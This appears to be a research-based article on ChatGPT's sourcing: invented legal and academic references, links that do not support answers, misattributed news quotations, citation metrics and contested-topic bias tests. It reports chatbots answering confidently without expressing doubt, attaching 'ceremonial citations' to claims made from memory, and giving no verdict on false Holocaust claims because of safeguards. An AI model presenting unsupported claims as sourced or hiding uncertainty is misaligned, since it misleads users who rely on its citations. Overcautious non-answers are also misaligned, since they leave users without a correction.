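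Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the main database of hallucinations in legal filings. It contained 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

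He may be right, but the numbers can't establish it. The fourth quarter was only a little more than half over, and courts often rule months after a filing. The errors may also have become harder to spot, because searching for a case won't expose a false quotation or a false statement of law. A federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes these forms (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

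The count is also of little use for judging ChatGPT in particular, because the model was not identified in most of the incidents up to December 2025, according to the website Social Science Space. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that no court mentioned. However, it does include some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

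An even broader British collection, Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, includes suspected and disputed incidents. Lee warns that an entry does not prove anyone used AI. People representing themselves account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. This doesn't show that lawyers are more careful, because Lee doesn't know how many filings each group made or how many of those filings involved AI.

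*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, divides more than 955 documented American cases by the roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, which gives a rate of about 0.002%. That is far too low as an estimate of how often AI invents a citation, because it leaves out every undetected fake and the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI. Charlotin thinks there aren't many incidents, all things considered. That is a reasonable view of the burden on courts, but it doesn't tell a ChatGPT user how far to trust a citation.

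An internet search can also turn up invented references. A British prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court in 2026, and the Guardian understood that it came from an AI response during an internet search, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

### Invented references in research papers

Research papers allow a better estimate because they contain millions of references that a computer can check. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles, and three archives of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They searched for each reference's title in large scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar.

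A reference can be real even if a search fails to find it, since the work may be obscure or the software may have misread the title. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before chatbots became common. They estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Their data run only to August, and they projected the rest of the year.

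By August 2025, an estimated 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive for social science and law, were fake. These rates are much lower than those in the experiments because most references in papers don't come from a chatbot and authors remove some of the fakes. The fakes were spread over many papers, with few in each, which suggests that authors accept a few bad suggestions among good ones. Papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI use had more fake references, but the study can't show which chatbot produced any given reference.

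Peer review catches few nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 preprints containing unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Even conspicuous fakes can survive. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) lists a 2025 conference paper that cites a preprint whose identification number is a row of X's.

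The estimate is probably too low because it counts only titles that don't exist and treats a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it. An invented reference can therefore pass as genuine if authors copy it from one another. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists.

Legal databases have a similar problem, because judges name fake cases in the decisions that condemn them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the legal database Lexis is adding a notice to such decisions, warning that they contain unverifiable citations. Someone who searches for an invented case or article may now find its name in a real document, so the only safe check is to find the work itself.

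## Real sources that do not say what the answer says

ChatGPT may cite a real work that does not contain the statement attributed to it. In tests of 2025 versions, journalists found serious sourcing problems in about a quarter of ChatGPT's answers about the news, and more than two thirds of ChatGPT's links failed an automated audit that used harder questions.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 paper on health misinformation, sets out three tests for a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Search does much to ensure that the source exists. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that a search-based tool for doctors gave in reply to 150 prompts, and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test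 whether the references supported the tool's answers.

### How links get into an answer

After ChatGPT has searched for pages and read them, it can write the answer and attach links in several ways. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, which concerns questions about hospital stays, compares three. The model can cite as it writes, write the whole answer and add citations afterwards, or write only from a fixed set of citations it has been given. Adding citations afterwards is risky because the system starts looking for support only once the text is finished. Readers can't tell from an answer which method produced it.

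Errors can occur at every step. The following examples come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o at the time.

ChatGPT can draw on unreliable pages when it searches the web. When the Czech broadcaster asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, doesn't wear suits, ChatGPT used a website that the Czech army's secret service had listed as a source of Russian disinformation. When asked why eastern Germans vote for the far-right party AfD, it relied on a Reddit thread.

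ChatGPT can also misreport a reliable source. It told the BBC that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still underway. The BBC's reviewer called the error unfair to the police. In another answer, ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", but the source had suggested that he lacked "preparation".

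Sometimes ChatGPT's statement probably doesn't come from the page it cites. In May 2025 the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT, in Swedish, who the Pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April, and one of its two links led to Wikipedia's article about Yle, which doesn't contain the claim. The model most likely answered from its training data, in which Francis was still Pope, and attached a page that the search had returned because the question mentioned Yle. Yle's journalists called such links "ceremonial citations".

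ChatGPT can credit the wrong person or outlet. It credited Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", though the page it cited correctly attributed the words to a Ukrainian minister.

ChatGPT can also alter quotations. It quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only the adjective in quotation marks, so ChatGPT probably extended the quotation to include "trade war".

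Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, provide some evidence of which step fails most often, which these examples don't show. In February 2026 they gave six chatbots, including GPT-5, 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC reports published the same day, in six languages. Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the search had found nothing useful. In another 32.7%, the chatbot had used a page on the right topic that gave different details. It had found the right page but misread it in only 3.3%.

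A BBC article in Hindi put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers. A chatbot got the question wrong because it relied on English-language pages, which gave 10–12%. Its link would still have supported its answer, so the error was a failure to find the intended article, not a misattribution.

The low figure for misreading also applies only to this kind of test, in which the model picks one of five options. A model that writes several paragraphs has more chances to misrepresent its sources, because it can do so in every sentence.

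### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers use two measures of how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines both measures. It treats each sentence as one statement and leaves out sentences that make no claim about the world, such as "Would you like to learn more?"

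Partial support makes precision slightly more complicated. If one page confirms the first half of a sentence and another page the second half, neither is enough by itself, but it would be unfair to count both as bad citations. Liu and colleagues therefore use

$$\text{precision}=\frac{T_{fs}+T_{ps}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of citations and $T_{fs}$ the number that fully support their sentence. $T_{ps}$ counts partly supporting citations, but only where the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

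Suppose someone asks for a short history of ChatGPT's models and receives the five sentences below. The sentences are true, but pages A to E are invented.

| Sentence | Links | What the linked pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. | A | A gives this date. |
| GPT-4 reached subscribers in March 2023, and GPT-4o came out in May 2024. | B, C | B covers only GPT-4, and C only GPT-4o. |
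| GPT-5 became the default model in August 2025. | A, D | D confirms this. A dates from 2022 and doesn't mention GPT-5. |
| OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. | E | E reports the retirement but gives no date. |
| GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff was August 2025. | None | |

The links fully support the first three sentences, so citation recall is 3/5, or 60%. There are six citations, because A appears twice. A supports the sentence about ChatGPT's release, and D supports the one about GPT-5. B and C also count, because together they support the whole sentence about GPT-4 and GPT-4o. E and the second use of A do not count, so citation precision is 4/6, or 67%.

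Neither measure is very useful alone. If this answer had kept only its first link, precision would be 100% and recall 20%. If every sentence linked to a hundred loosely related pages, recall might reach 100% while precision fell close to zero.

The measures also don't test whether a statement is true. Every sentence in the example is correct, yet two of the five lack full support. A false sentence would count as supported if the linked page contained the same error.

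### Whether the model used the page

Even if a page fully supports the sentence that cites it, the sentence may not have come from that page. ChatGPT could have written its own release date from memory and then found page A to go with it. Faithfulness here means that the model used the cited page to write the sentence.

If a model generates claims from its training and then searches for pages to cite, its answers will often seem well sourced, because many of these claims are true and some page will confirm them. When a claim is false, no good page will match it, and the model may cite a bad one, as probably happened with the Pope.

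One way to test faithfulness is to change a fact on the page and see whether the answer changes, but this requires control over what the model reads. Testers who only compare ChatGPT's finished answers with the pages it links to can measure recall and precision but not faithfulness.

Some indirect evidence comes from a test by Suzgun and colleagues. With web search switched off, the models they retested still answered 51% to 61% of the news questions correctly, compared with 89% to 97% with search and 20% for random guessing. The events were too recent for the training data, so the models must have worked out many answers from background knowledge and the wording of the options. Search clearly improved accuracy, but a correct answer with a relevant link is weak evidence that the model needed the page. In 8.2% of the wrong answers, the chatbot had overridden the evidence it found with its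 own reasoning or prior beliefs. That figure excludes cases in which it did the same and happened to be right.

Following sources more faithfully would not always make answers more accurate. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites the ClashEval experiment, in which models replaced correct answers with incorrect ones from retrieved text more than 60% of the time.

### How often the links support the answer

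Early AI search tools did poorly on both measures. In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They left out ChatGPT because it didn't yet provide citations within its answers. Human reviewers found an average citation recall of 51.5% and an average precision of 74.5%.

YouChat, with a recall of 11.1%, pulled the average down. The other three averaged 65%.

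The tools whose answers people found most helpful had the least precise citations. The correlation was −0.96, but it was calculated from the averages of only four tools, and four points can easily line up by chance. Liu and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. Bing Chat, which had the highest precision and the lowest helpfulness score, often copied sentences from the pages it cited. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution and cited them accurately, but they did little to answer the question.

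By 2025 ChatGPT could search the web and link to sources. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a system called SourceCheckup to test seven models on 800 medical questions, comparing about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Across the models, between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support, and some sources contradicted the answers that cited them. Doctors who independently assessed the results confirmed them.

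The two figures for GPT-4o suggest that its unsupported statements were concentrated in some of its medical answers. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported ($0.7^5$), but slightly more than half were. Some answers must therefore have been much worse sourced than the average suggests.

The DeepTRACE audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues covers GPT-5. In August 2025 they asked nine AI search and research tools 303 questions through the tools' public websites. There were 168 debate questions, many of them leading, and 135 questions from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. GPT-5 was also used to split each answer into statements and judge whether each listed source supported each statement. The audit's "citation accuracy" is close to citation precision, but it gives no credit when two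 links support a statement only in combination.

ChatGPT's citation accuracy depended heavily on the mode. GPT-5 scored 31.4% with ordinary web search, the lowest in the audit, and 79.1% in deep research, the highest. Deep research is a slower mode that runs many searches and writes a long report. Three rival search tools scored between 40% and 68%.

A smaller share of deep research's citations were wrong, but its average report contained about four times as many wrong citations as an ordinary search answer. The reports averaged about 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, or roughly 198 citations, of which about 41 would have been wrong. An ordinary search answer had about 14 citations, of which about ten were wrong.

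The audit also reports that 58.9% of GPT-5's relevant statements with ordinary search, and 12.5% with deep research, were not supported by any of the listed sources. These figures look doubtful because, in both modes, the percentages of unsupported and relevant statements add up to exactly 100%. The definitions don't require this, and it happens for no other system in the table. The two measures may have been mixed up, so the figures for citation accuracy are safer to use.

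Even those figures may be too low for ordinary search. GPT-5 gave only 0.4 citations per statement in that mode, so one link may have been meant to cover several sentences. If the software assigned the link only to the last sentence, a good link could count as a bad one. The automatic judge also agreed only moderately with people, with a correlation of 0.62 on 100 sample judgments. These weaknesses could explain part of the gap between the two modes, but hardly all of it.

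A statement can be true even if the linked page doesn't support it. This is probably the main reason DeepTRACE found a citation accuracy of 31.4% while OpenAI, also in August 2025, found that fewer than one in ten of GPT-5's claims were false when it could search. The two also used different questions, and DeepTRACE's were harder. Most of ChatGPT's badly cited statements may well be correct, but a reader who wants to check one has to search for another source.

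### Credit to the wrong outlet

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify a news article from an excerpt. It published the results in March in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR).

The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. This should have been easy, because they used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

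CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the AI search tools it tested gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries overall. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, or 67%. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT never declined to answer and expressed doubt only 15 times, so it gave at least 119 of its wrong answers without a warning.

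The test shows that ChatGPT would name a source when it couldn't find the right one. But the researchers asked each question only once, and few people use ChatGPT the way they did, so the results don't measure how often ordinary answers credit the wrong source.

ChatGPT can also cite a copy of an article instead of the original. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages for it, but ChatGPT cited a version of one of the paper's articles on Yahoo News. The copy works as well as the original for checking a fact, but it is less useful to a reader who wants to judge who did the reporting or see whether the publisher later corrected the article.

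More often, ChatGPT doesn't mention the outlet that did the reporting. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested GPT-5-mini with web search through OpenAI's API on 140 recent Canadian news articles. When they asked plain questions about the topics, 54% of the answers covered some of what was distinctive in the original article, but only 29% linked to any Canadian news site. The model almost never credited the newsroom behind the story. When they named the outlet in the question and asked for citations, the model named it in 86% of answers and linked to a Canadian news site in 59%.

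### News answers in 14 languages

The BBC/EBU study is the broadest test of how ChatGPT uses news sources. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from audiences, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorializing.

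The table shows the share of answers with problems that the journalists considered significant. The last column covers only the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation. Its figure for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined is an estimate based on the overall rate and the rates for the other two assistants.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | About 11%, with Perplexity |
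| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | About 11%, with ChatGPT |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 12% |

Across the four assistants, 45% of answers had a significant problem and 31% had sourcing problems. Without Gemini, those figures would be 34% and 18%. ChatGPT was close to the other two assistants overall but clearly worse on sourcing. All four had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, in 18% to 22% of answers.

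A sourcing problem could be a cited page that didn't contain the claim, an answer with no sources, or a false or uncheckable statement about where the information came from. The 24% for ChatGPT therefore includes problems other than misattribution. ChatGPT also made up some links.

When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave a detailed reply and cited two sources, but many of its numbers weren't in either source. SRF's journalists found it nearly impossible to tell which numbers were real.

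Quotation errors matter more than their number suggests, because readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact. ChatGPT used direct quotations in 262 of its 678 answers. If its own error rate was near the combined rate of 11%, about 29 of those answers had a serious error in a quotation.

### Blocked pages, interested judges and newer models

Publishers' restrictions are partly to blame for poor sourcing. A model that can't open the original article has to rely on a copy or a summary. In the February 2026 test by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-5 gave a link in 97.8% of its answers but cited the BBC in only 0.2%, although every question came from a BBC article. The BBC tells AI companies not to crawl its site, and IPPR's *Revealed*, an analysis by a British think tank, concludes that ChatGPT appears to comply.

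GPT-5 still answered 85.0% of those questions correctly, so other pages often contained the same facts. (The score would have been lower without the multiple-choice options. In a one-day comparison, the six chatbots lost 16 to 17 percentage points on average when they had to write their own answers.)

Blocked access better explains why ChatGPT omits a credit than why it gives a false one. If ChatGPT can't read an article, it can report that it can't or cite the page it did read. It cited the BBC's article on Peter Sullivan, so it had evidently found it, but it still got the order of events wrong. Access did not ensure correct attribution in the Tow Center's test either. The *San Francisco Chronicle* allowed OpenAI's search crawler, and its owner had a content deal with the company, but ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten articles and gave no web address for it.

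Another objection to the BBC/EBU results is that journalists were judging how chatbots treated their own employers' work. Broadcasters have a stake in the outcome. The report calls for more control over how AI companies use their content, and Canada's public broadcaster is among the media organizations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The line between "some" and "significant" problems is also a matter of judgment, and a journalist may find a missing nuance more serious than an ordinary reader would.

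The objection is weaker against the individual cases, because anyone can check whether a quotation appears on the page. The journalists were also not unusually harsh compared with other testers. SourceCheckup and DeepTRACE, which had no broadcasters among their judges, found unsupported statements or links at rates at least as high, though they used different kinds of questions.

The instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material may have distorted the results more than the choice of judges. Few users add such an instruction, and it can lead a chatbot to name an outlet it hasn't drawn on. The report suggests the instruction as a possible cause of Gemini's false claims about its sources. Bridgman and Owen's results for GPT-5-mini also show how much the wording of a question can change how a model credits outlets. ChatGPT's 24% might have been lower without the instruction, but more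 of its answers would have credited no source.

Newer versions have probably improved. Across all four assistants, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a similar BBC test in December 2024 to 37% in the BBC's part of the mid-2025 study. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, and the BBC's journalists found fewer sourcing problems in its answers but no improvement in accuracy. The better sourcing suggests that OpenAI had improved the search system or updated GPT-4o, though the BBC also switched from ChatGPT's enterprise version to the free one.

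The latest model in the tests described here is GPT-5, and ChatGPT has since moved to GPT-6. OpenAI reports that fewer of GPT-5.2's answers contain errors when the model searches the web, but its graders looked for false claims and did not check whether the links supported the true ones.

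## Contested subjects: what counts as an error, and what tests have found

In May 2023 researchers asked GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's API and without web search, whether free trade is preferable to tariffs for the United States. It replied that it had no personal opinions, then said that economists generally agree free trade is preferable and gave arguments only for free trade. *AI in the Gray* (Ghafouri, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) presents this as an extreme case of a one-sided answer. One could object that most economists do favor free trade, so GPT-3.5 described expert opinion correctly.

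A question is contested when the public, experts or both disagree about it, whether over facts or values. A fact-checker can look up a birthday or a court citation, but on a contested question must first decide what a right answer would contain, and two careful people may decide differently.

### Four kinds of dispute

The public sometimes disagrees about a question that the evidence has settled, such as whether COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips. The correct answer is no, perhaps with an explanation of where the idea came from. The typical error is false balance, which means presenting two positions as roughly equal when the evidence strongly favors one. "Some say the vaccines contain microchips, while others disagree" accurately reports what people say, but it misleads anyone who wants to know what the vaccines contain. Another possible error is evasion, in which ChatGPT says only that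 the subject is sensitive.

Experts can also disagree, as physicists do about what happens when someone measures a quantum particle. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the measurement makes the particle's many possible states collapse into one. In the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Both make the same predictions, so experiments haven't settled the matter. A correct answer describes the main positions and presents the question as open. An answer that presents the collapse as an established fact overstates what is known, even if it matches many textbooks, and one that omits many-worlds is incomplete.

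Disputes over values are different because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. No fact-checker could confirm an answer to "Should euthanasia be legal?" ChatGPT can still answer the question well by describing existing laws accurately and giving the best arguments on each side. An answer is bad if it states one moral view as fact, omits a side or refuses to discuss the subject. If ChatGPT misstates which countries allow euthanasia, that is a hallucination regardless of the reader's moral views.

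Finally, people may disagree about which words or borders to use. Indonesia governs the western half of the island of New Guinea, and an independence movement rejects its rule. Supporters of independence call the whole territory West Papua, while Indonesia uses that name for one of its provinces there. "West Papua is a province of Indonesia" is therefore accurate if it refers to the province, but presents a disputed claim as fact if it refers to the whole territory. A correct answer makes clear who governs the territory, who objects and whose name for it is being used.

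Many questions combine several of these disputes. Economists can study how tariffs affect prices, but whether free trade is "preferable" also depends on how much lower prices are worth if some workers lose their jobs. GPT-3.5's answer on free trade may have reported economists' views correctly and still have been a partial truth, because it left out that value judgment, which economics can't settle.

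### OpenAI's rules for contested topics

OpenAI (2025) addresses most of these disputes in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, ChatGPT should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as euthanasia, it should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it should say plainly that fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong.

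OpenAI also rules out false neutrality. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, ChatGPT should say yes rather than call it a complex question with many perspectives. On sensitive subjects, it should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting or citing someone. One of OpenAI's examples concerns the jirga, a traditional council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. ChatGPT may report that some jirga rulings have been criticized on human rights grounds, but it shouldn't add that modern courts should replace the councils.

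When there are several significant views, ChatGPT should present the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". But acceptance and evidence can conflict. Millions of people may accept a false belief, and a new finding may have strong evidence but few supporters. The rule for factual questions suggests that evidence should take priority, but it helps less when experts are divided and each side thinks the evidence supports it.

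In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec as a whole. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84% and 87%. The test has 596 prompts for 225 points of the document, an average of fewer than three per point, which is far too few to show how ChatGPT handles contested subjects.

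### Whose view decides the score?

Anyone who grades an answer for balance has to decide which positions deserve space and how much. A grader who considers the case for free trade settled will pass GPT-3.5's answer, while one who sees trade as a political choice will fail it, so the score may depend as much on the grader as on the model. Using a language model as the grader doesn't avoid the problem, because its standard of balance comes from its training. In both the compliance test and OpenAI's evaluation of political bias, GPT-5 Thinking graded its own answers along with those of other OpenAI models.

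Researchers can use graders from opposing sides. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers on contentious topics. Oversensitivity to criticism of their own side could explain the Republicans' perception, but not the Democrats'. A perceived slant isn't necessarily an error, though, because a correct answer will look partisan to both sides if the evidence favors one party's position.

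Another response is to compare how a model treats the two sides. Anthropic does this with "Paired Prompts", which are requests on the same topic from opposite political positions. The grader judges only whether the model treated both requests alike, not which side is right. This suits disputes over values but works poorly for settled questions, because a model that argued equally well for a round and a flat Earth would get full marks.

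The choice of grader affects the results even when prompts are paired. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts that Claude had graded. GPT-5 sometimes disagreed with Claude by rating a pair as even-handed when one of the two responses was polite and neutral but had not done what the user asked.

A tester can also ask only narrow questions and decide the right answers in advance. This removes most of the judgment from grading, but the tester has to use judgment in choosing the questions instead.

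### The majority view in the training texts

Contested subjects are harder for a language model partly because it learns from how often people write something. Suppose that 90% of the texts about quantum measurement describe the Copenhagen interpretation and 10% describe many-worlds. A model that chose between them with those probabilities would give the Copenhagen account in nine answers out of ten, and one that always chose the most likely continuation would give it every time. The majority view in the texts may also differ from the majority view among experts, because popular accounts outnumber research papers and often repeat each other's simplifications.

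Post-training can teach a model to mention other views. Ghafouri and colleagues, from the University of Surrey, IMDEA Networks in Madrid and other institutions, put about 2,800 topics from Kialo, a website for structured debates, to six OpenAI models and Microsoft's Bing AI as they stood in May 2023. One of the older OpenAI models simply answered yes when asked whether everyone should have the right and the means to decide when and how to die. With one exception, OpenAI's newer models gave fewer direct verdicts like this and more answers with arguments on both sides.

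GPT-3.5's arguments on social and political topics still leaned libertarian, with 778 classed as libertarian, 96 as authoritarian and 3,321 as having no clear leaning. Even when the topic itself leaned authoritarian, libertarian arguments outnumbered authoritarian ones by 144 to 41. Arguments on economic topics were more evenly split, with 93 left-wing and 64 right-wing.

GPT-3.5 did the classifying itself, though Ghafouri and colleagues checked samples by hand and found its labels mostly accurate. A bigger problem is that nobody knows the right ratio. In a debate about whether the government should censor newspapers, for example, one side may have more good arguments. The counts are therefore evidence of a lean, but not of how much of it was a mistake.

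The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 for pros and cons and found a difference in wording. On abortion rights, it stated as a pro that women have the right to control their own bodies, while the first con was that "some people believe" life begins at conception. A reader could easily take the pros for ChatGPT's own view and the cons for what only some people think. GPT-3.5 used distancing phrases like this for 4% of authoritarian arguments and 0.4% of libertarian ones. Because few arguments on either side had such a phrase, the effect on a typical answer was small.

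### The same claim in three languages

The majority view can differ from one language to another, and some languages have much less text for a model to learn from. Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues (2023), in *In Generative AI We Trust*, compared ChatGPT, which answered from memory, with Bing Chat, which could search the web. They wrote 25 statements about COVID-19, Russia's war against Ukraine, the Holocaust, climate change and LGBTQ+ issues. On each subject, three were false, one was true and one was borderline (partly true but misleading).

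Each chatbot had to judge every statement in English, Russian and Ukrainian. The researchers presented each one without a source and also attributed it to American officials, Russian officials, American social media users and Russian social media users, which made 375 prompts per chatbot. These are the shares of correct verdicts:

| Language | ChatGPT | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|
| English | 79% | 66% |
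| Russian | 70% | 70% |
| Ukrainian | 68% | 66% |

ChatGPT's average score of 72% was only 12 percentage points above the 60% that a program would have scored by calling every statement false. The gap between English and Ukrainian comes to about 14 of the 125 prompts in each language, and all of those prompts used the same 25 statements. The language of the prompt had no statistically significant effect on how often the chatbots gave a wrong verdict.

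The chatbots were significantly more likely to give no verdict in Russian and Ukrainian than in English, and also when the statement concerned the Holocaust or the war in Ukraine. Bing Chat gave no verdict on 14% of the Russian prompts and 10% of the Ukrainian ones. ChatGPT did so less often.

Kuznetsova and colleagues suspect that the developers' safeguards for sensitive subjects caused some of these non-answers. If so, the safeguards backfired, because a user unsure about a false Holocaust claim gets no correction.

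These results describe ChatGPT as it was in 2023. Search has since given it access to more text in every language, but search can also introduce the views of another language's press into an answer. For example, a chatbot used English-language pages to answer the Hindi question about Indian sailors.

### Vague answers about national disputes

An answer can sound neutral while leaving out the dispute. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of eight chatbots for the Media and Journalism Research Center during 2025. The tests covered 30 sensitive subjects in 15 countries, such as caste in India, secularism in France and the legacy of the military dictatorship in Argentina. One group of experts wrote or verified a reference paragraph on each subject. A separate group used these paragraphs as a guide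 and scored the chatbots' answers, in English and local languages, from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

ChatGPT averaged 4.10, behind Grok at 4.59 and Gemini at 4.35. Meta AI was last with 3.63. ChatGPT's default model changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, so its score may reflect both models.

Two of the four criteria behind ChatGPT's average of 4.10, neutrality and tone, concern style. An answer with top marks for those two would reach 4.10 with only 3.2 each for factuality and balance. Dragomir and colleagues don't report ChatGPT's score for each criterion. Across the eight chatbots, balance was the weak point in several countries, averaging 3.38 for Peru and 3.50 for both France and India.

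The experts' comments explain the low scores for balance. Chatbots often described French secularism as a constitutional principle that causes "tensions", but left out the 2004 law on religious symbols in schools and the 2010 ban on face coverings. On West Papua, they described long-standing tensions and conflicts over self-determination without fully covering the allegations of abuse by security forces. Such answers are subtly evasive. They can still score well for neutrality, and would do well on a test that measured only tone, because the easiest way to avoid partisan language is to leave out what the parties disagree about.

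Several chatbots did give detailed accounts of a sensitive subject, Egypt's persecution of LGBTQ+ people, including police raids, online entrapment and the use of laws against "debauchery". Dragomir and colleagues point to decades of reports by human rights organizations and the international press, which gave the models plenty to learn from. How detailed a chatbot's answer is may therefore depend more on how much people have written about a dispute, and how easy that writing is to find, than on how bitter the dispute is.

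The study's evidence is weaker for its claim that chatbots handle contested history worse than social policy. Answers about historical memory and corruption averaged 3.98 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.13 for subjects such as health care. The gap is small, and the researchers acknowledge that another panel might have scored some subjects differently.

### Falsehoods of the left and the right

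Just Facts, an American research institute, asked only narrow questions. It gave four chatbots, including the paid version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.5, 100 multiple-choice questions designed to draw out falsehoods from one side of American politics or the other. Its president, James Agresti, presented the results in August 2026 in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance*. The results come from the political right. Issues & Insights is a conservative opinion site that tells potential donors it is willing to risk "being targeted by the left", and Agresti begins with a long list of studies that found left-wing bias in language models.

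One question was whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation, as Donald Trump had claimed. In 2020 it ranked fifth among 36 developed countries. Another was whether government funding per college student, adjusted for inflation, has risen or fallen since 2000. According to Just Facts, it has risen by 31%, though Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had said it fell.

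| Chatbot | Correct on questions aimed at right-wing falsehoods | Correct on questions aimed at left-wing falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% |

The four chatbots gave 74 wrong answers in total. That total and the percentages in the table fit only one split of the 100 questions, with 33 aimed at falsehoods of the right and 67 at falsehoods of the left. ChatGPT therefore got 2 of the 33 and 17 of the 67 wrong. It was the only chatbot with a statistically significant difference between its error rates on the two sets.

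Just Facts wrote down its method before it started and published all the questions and answers, so anyone who distrusts the grading can check it. The choice of questions is more open to doubt. If the left-wing falsehoods were harder to recognize, a model with no slant would do worse on them. That can't be the whole explanation, because Grok did better on those questions than on the others. Comparing two models on the same questions is safer than comparing one model's scores on two different sets. ChatGPT was clearly better than Grok at rejecting right-wing falsehoods and somewhat worse at rejecting left-wing ones.

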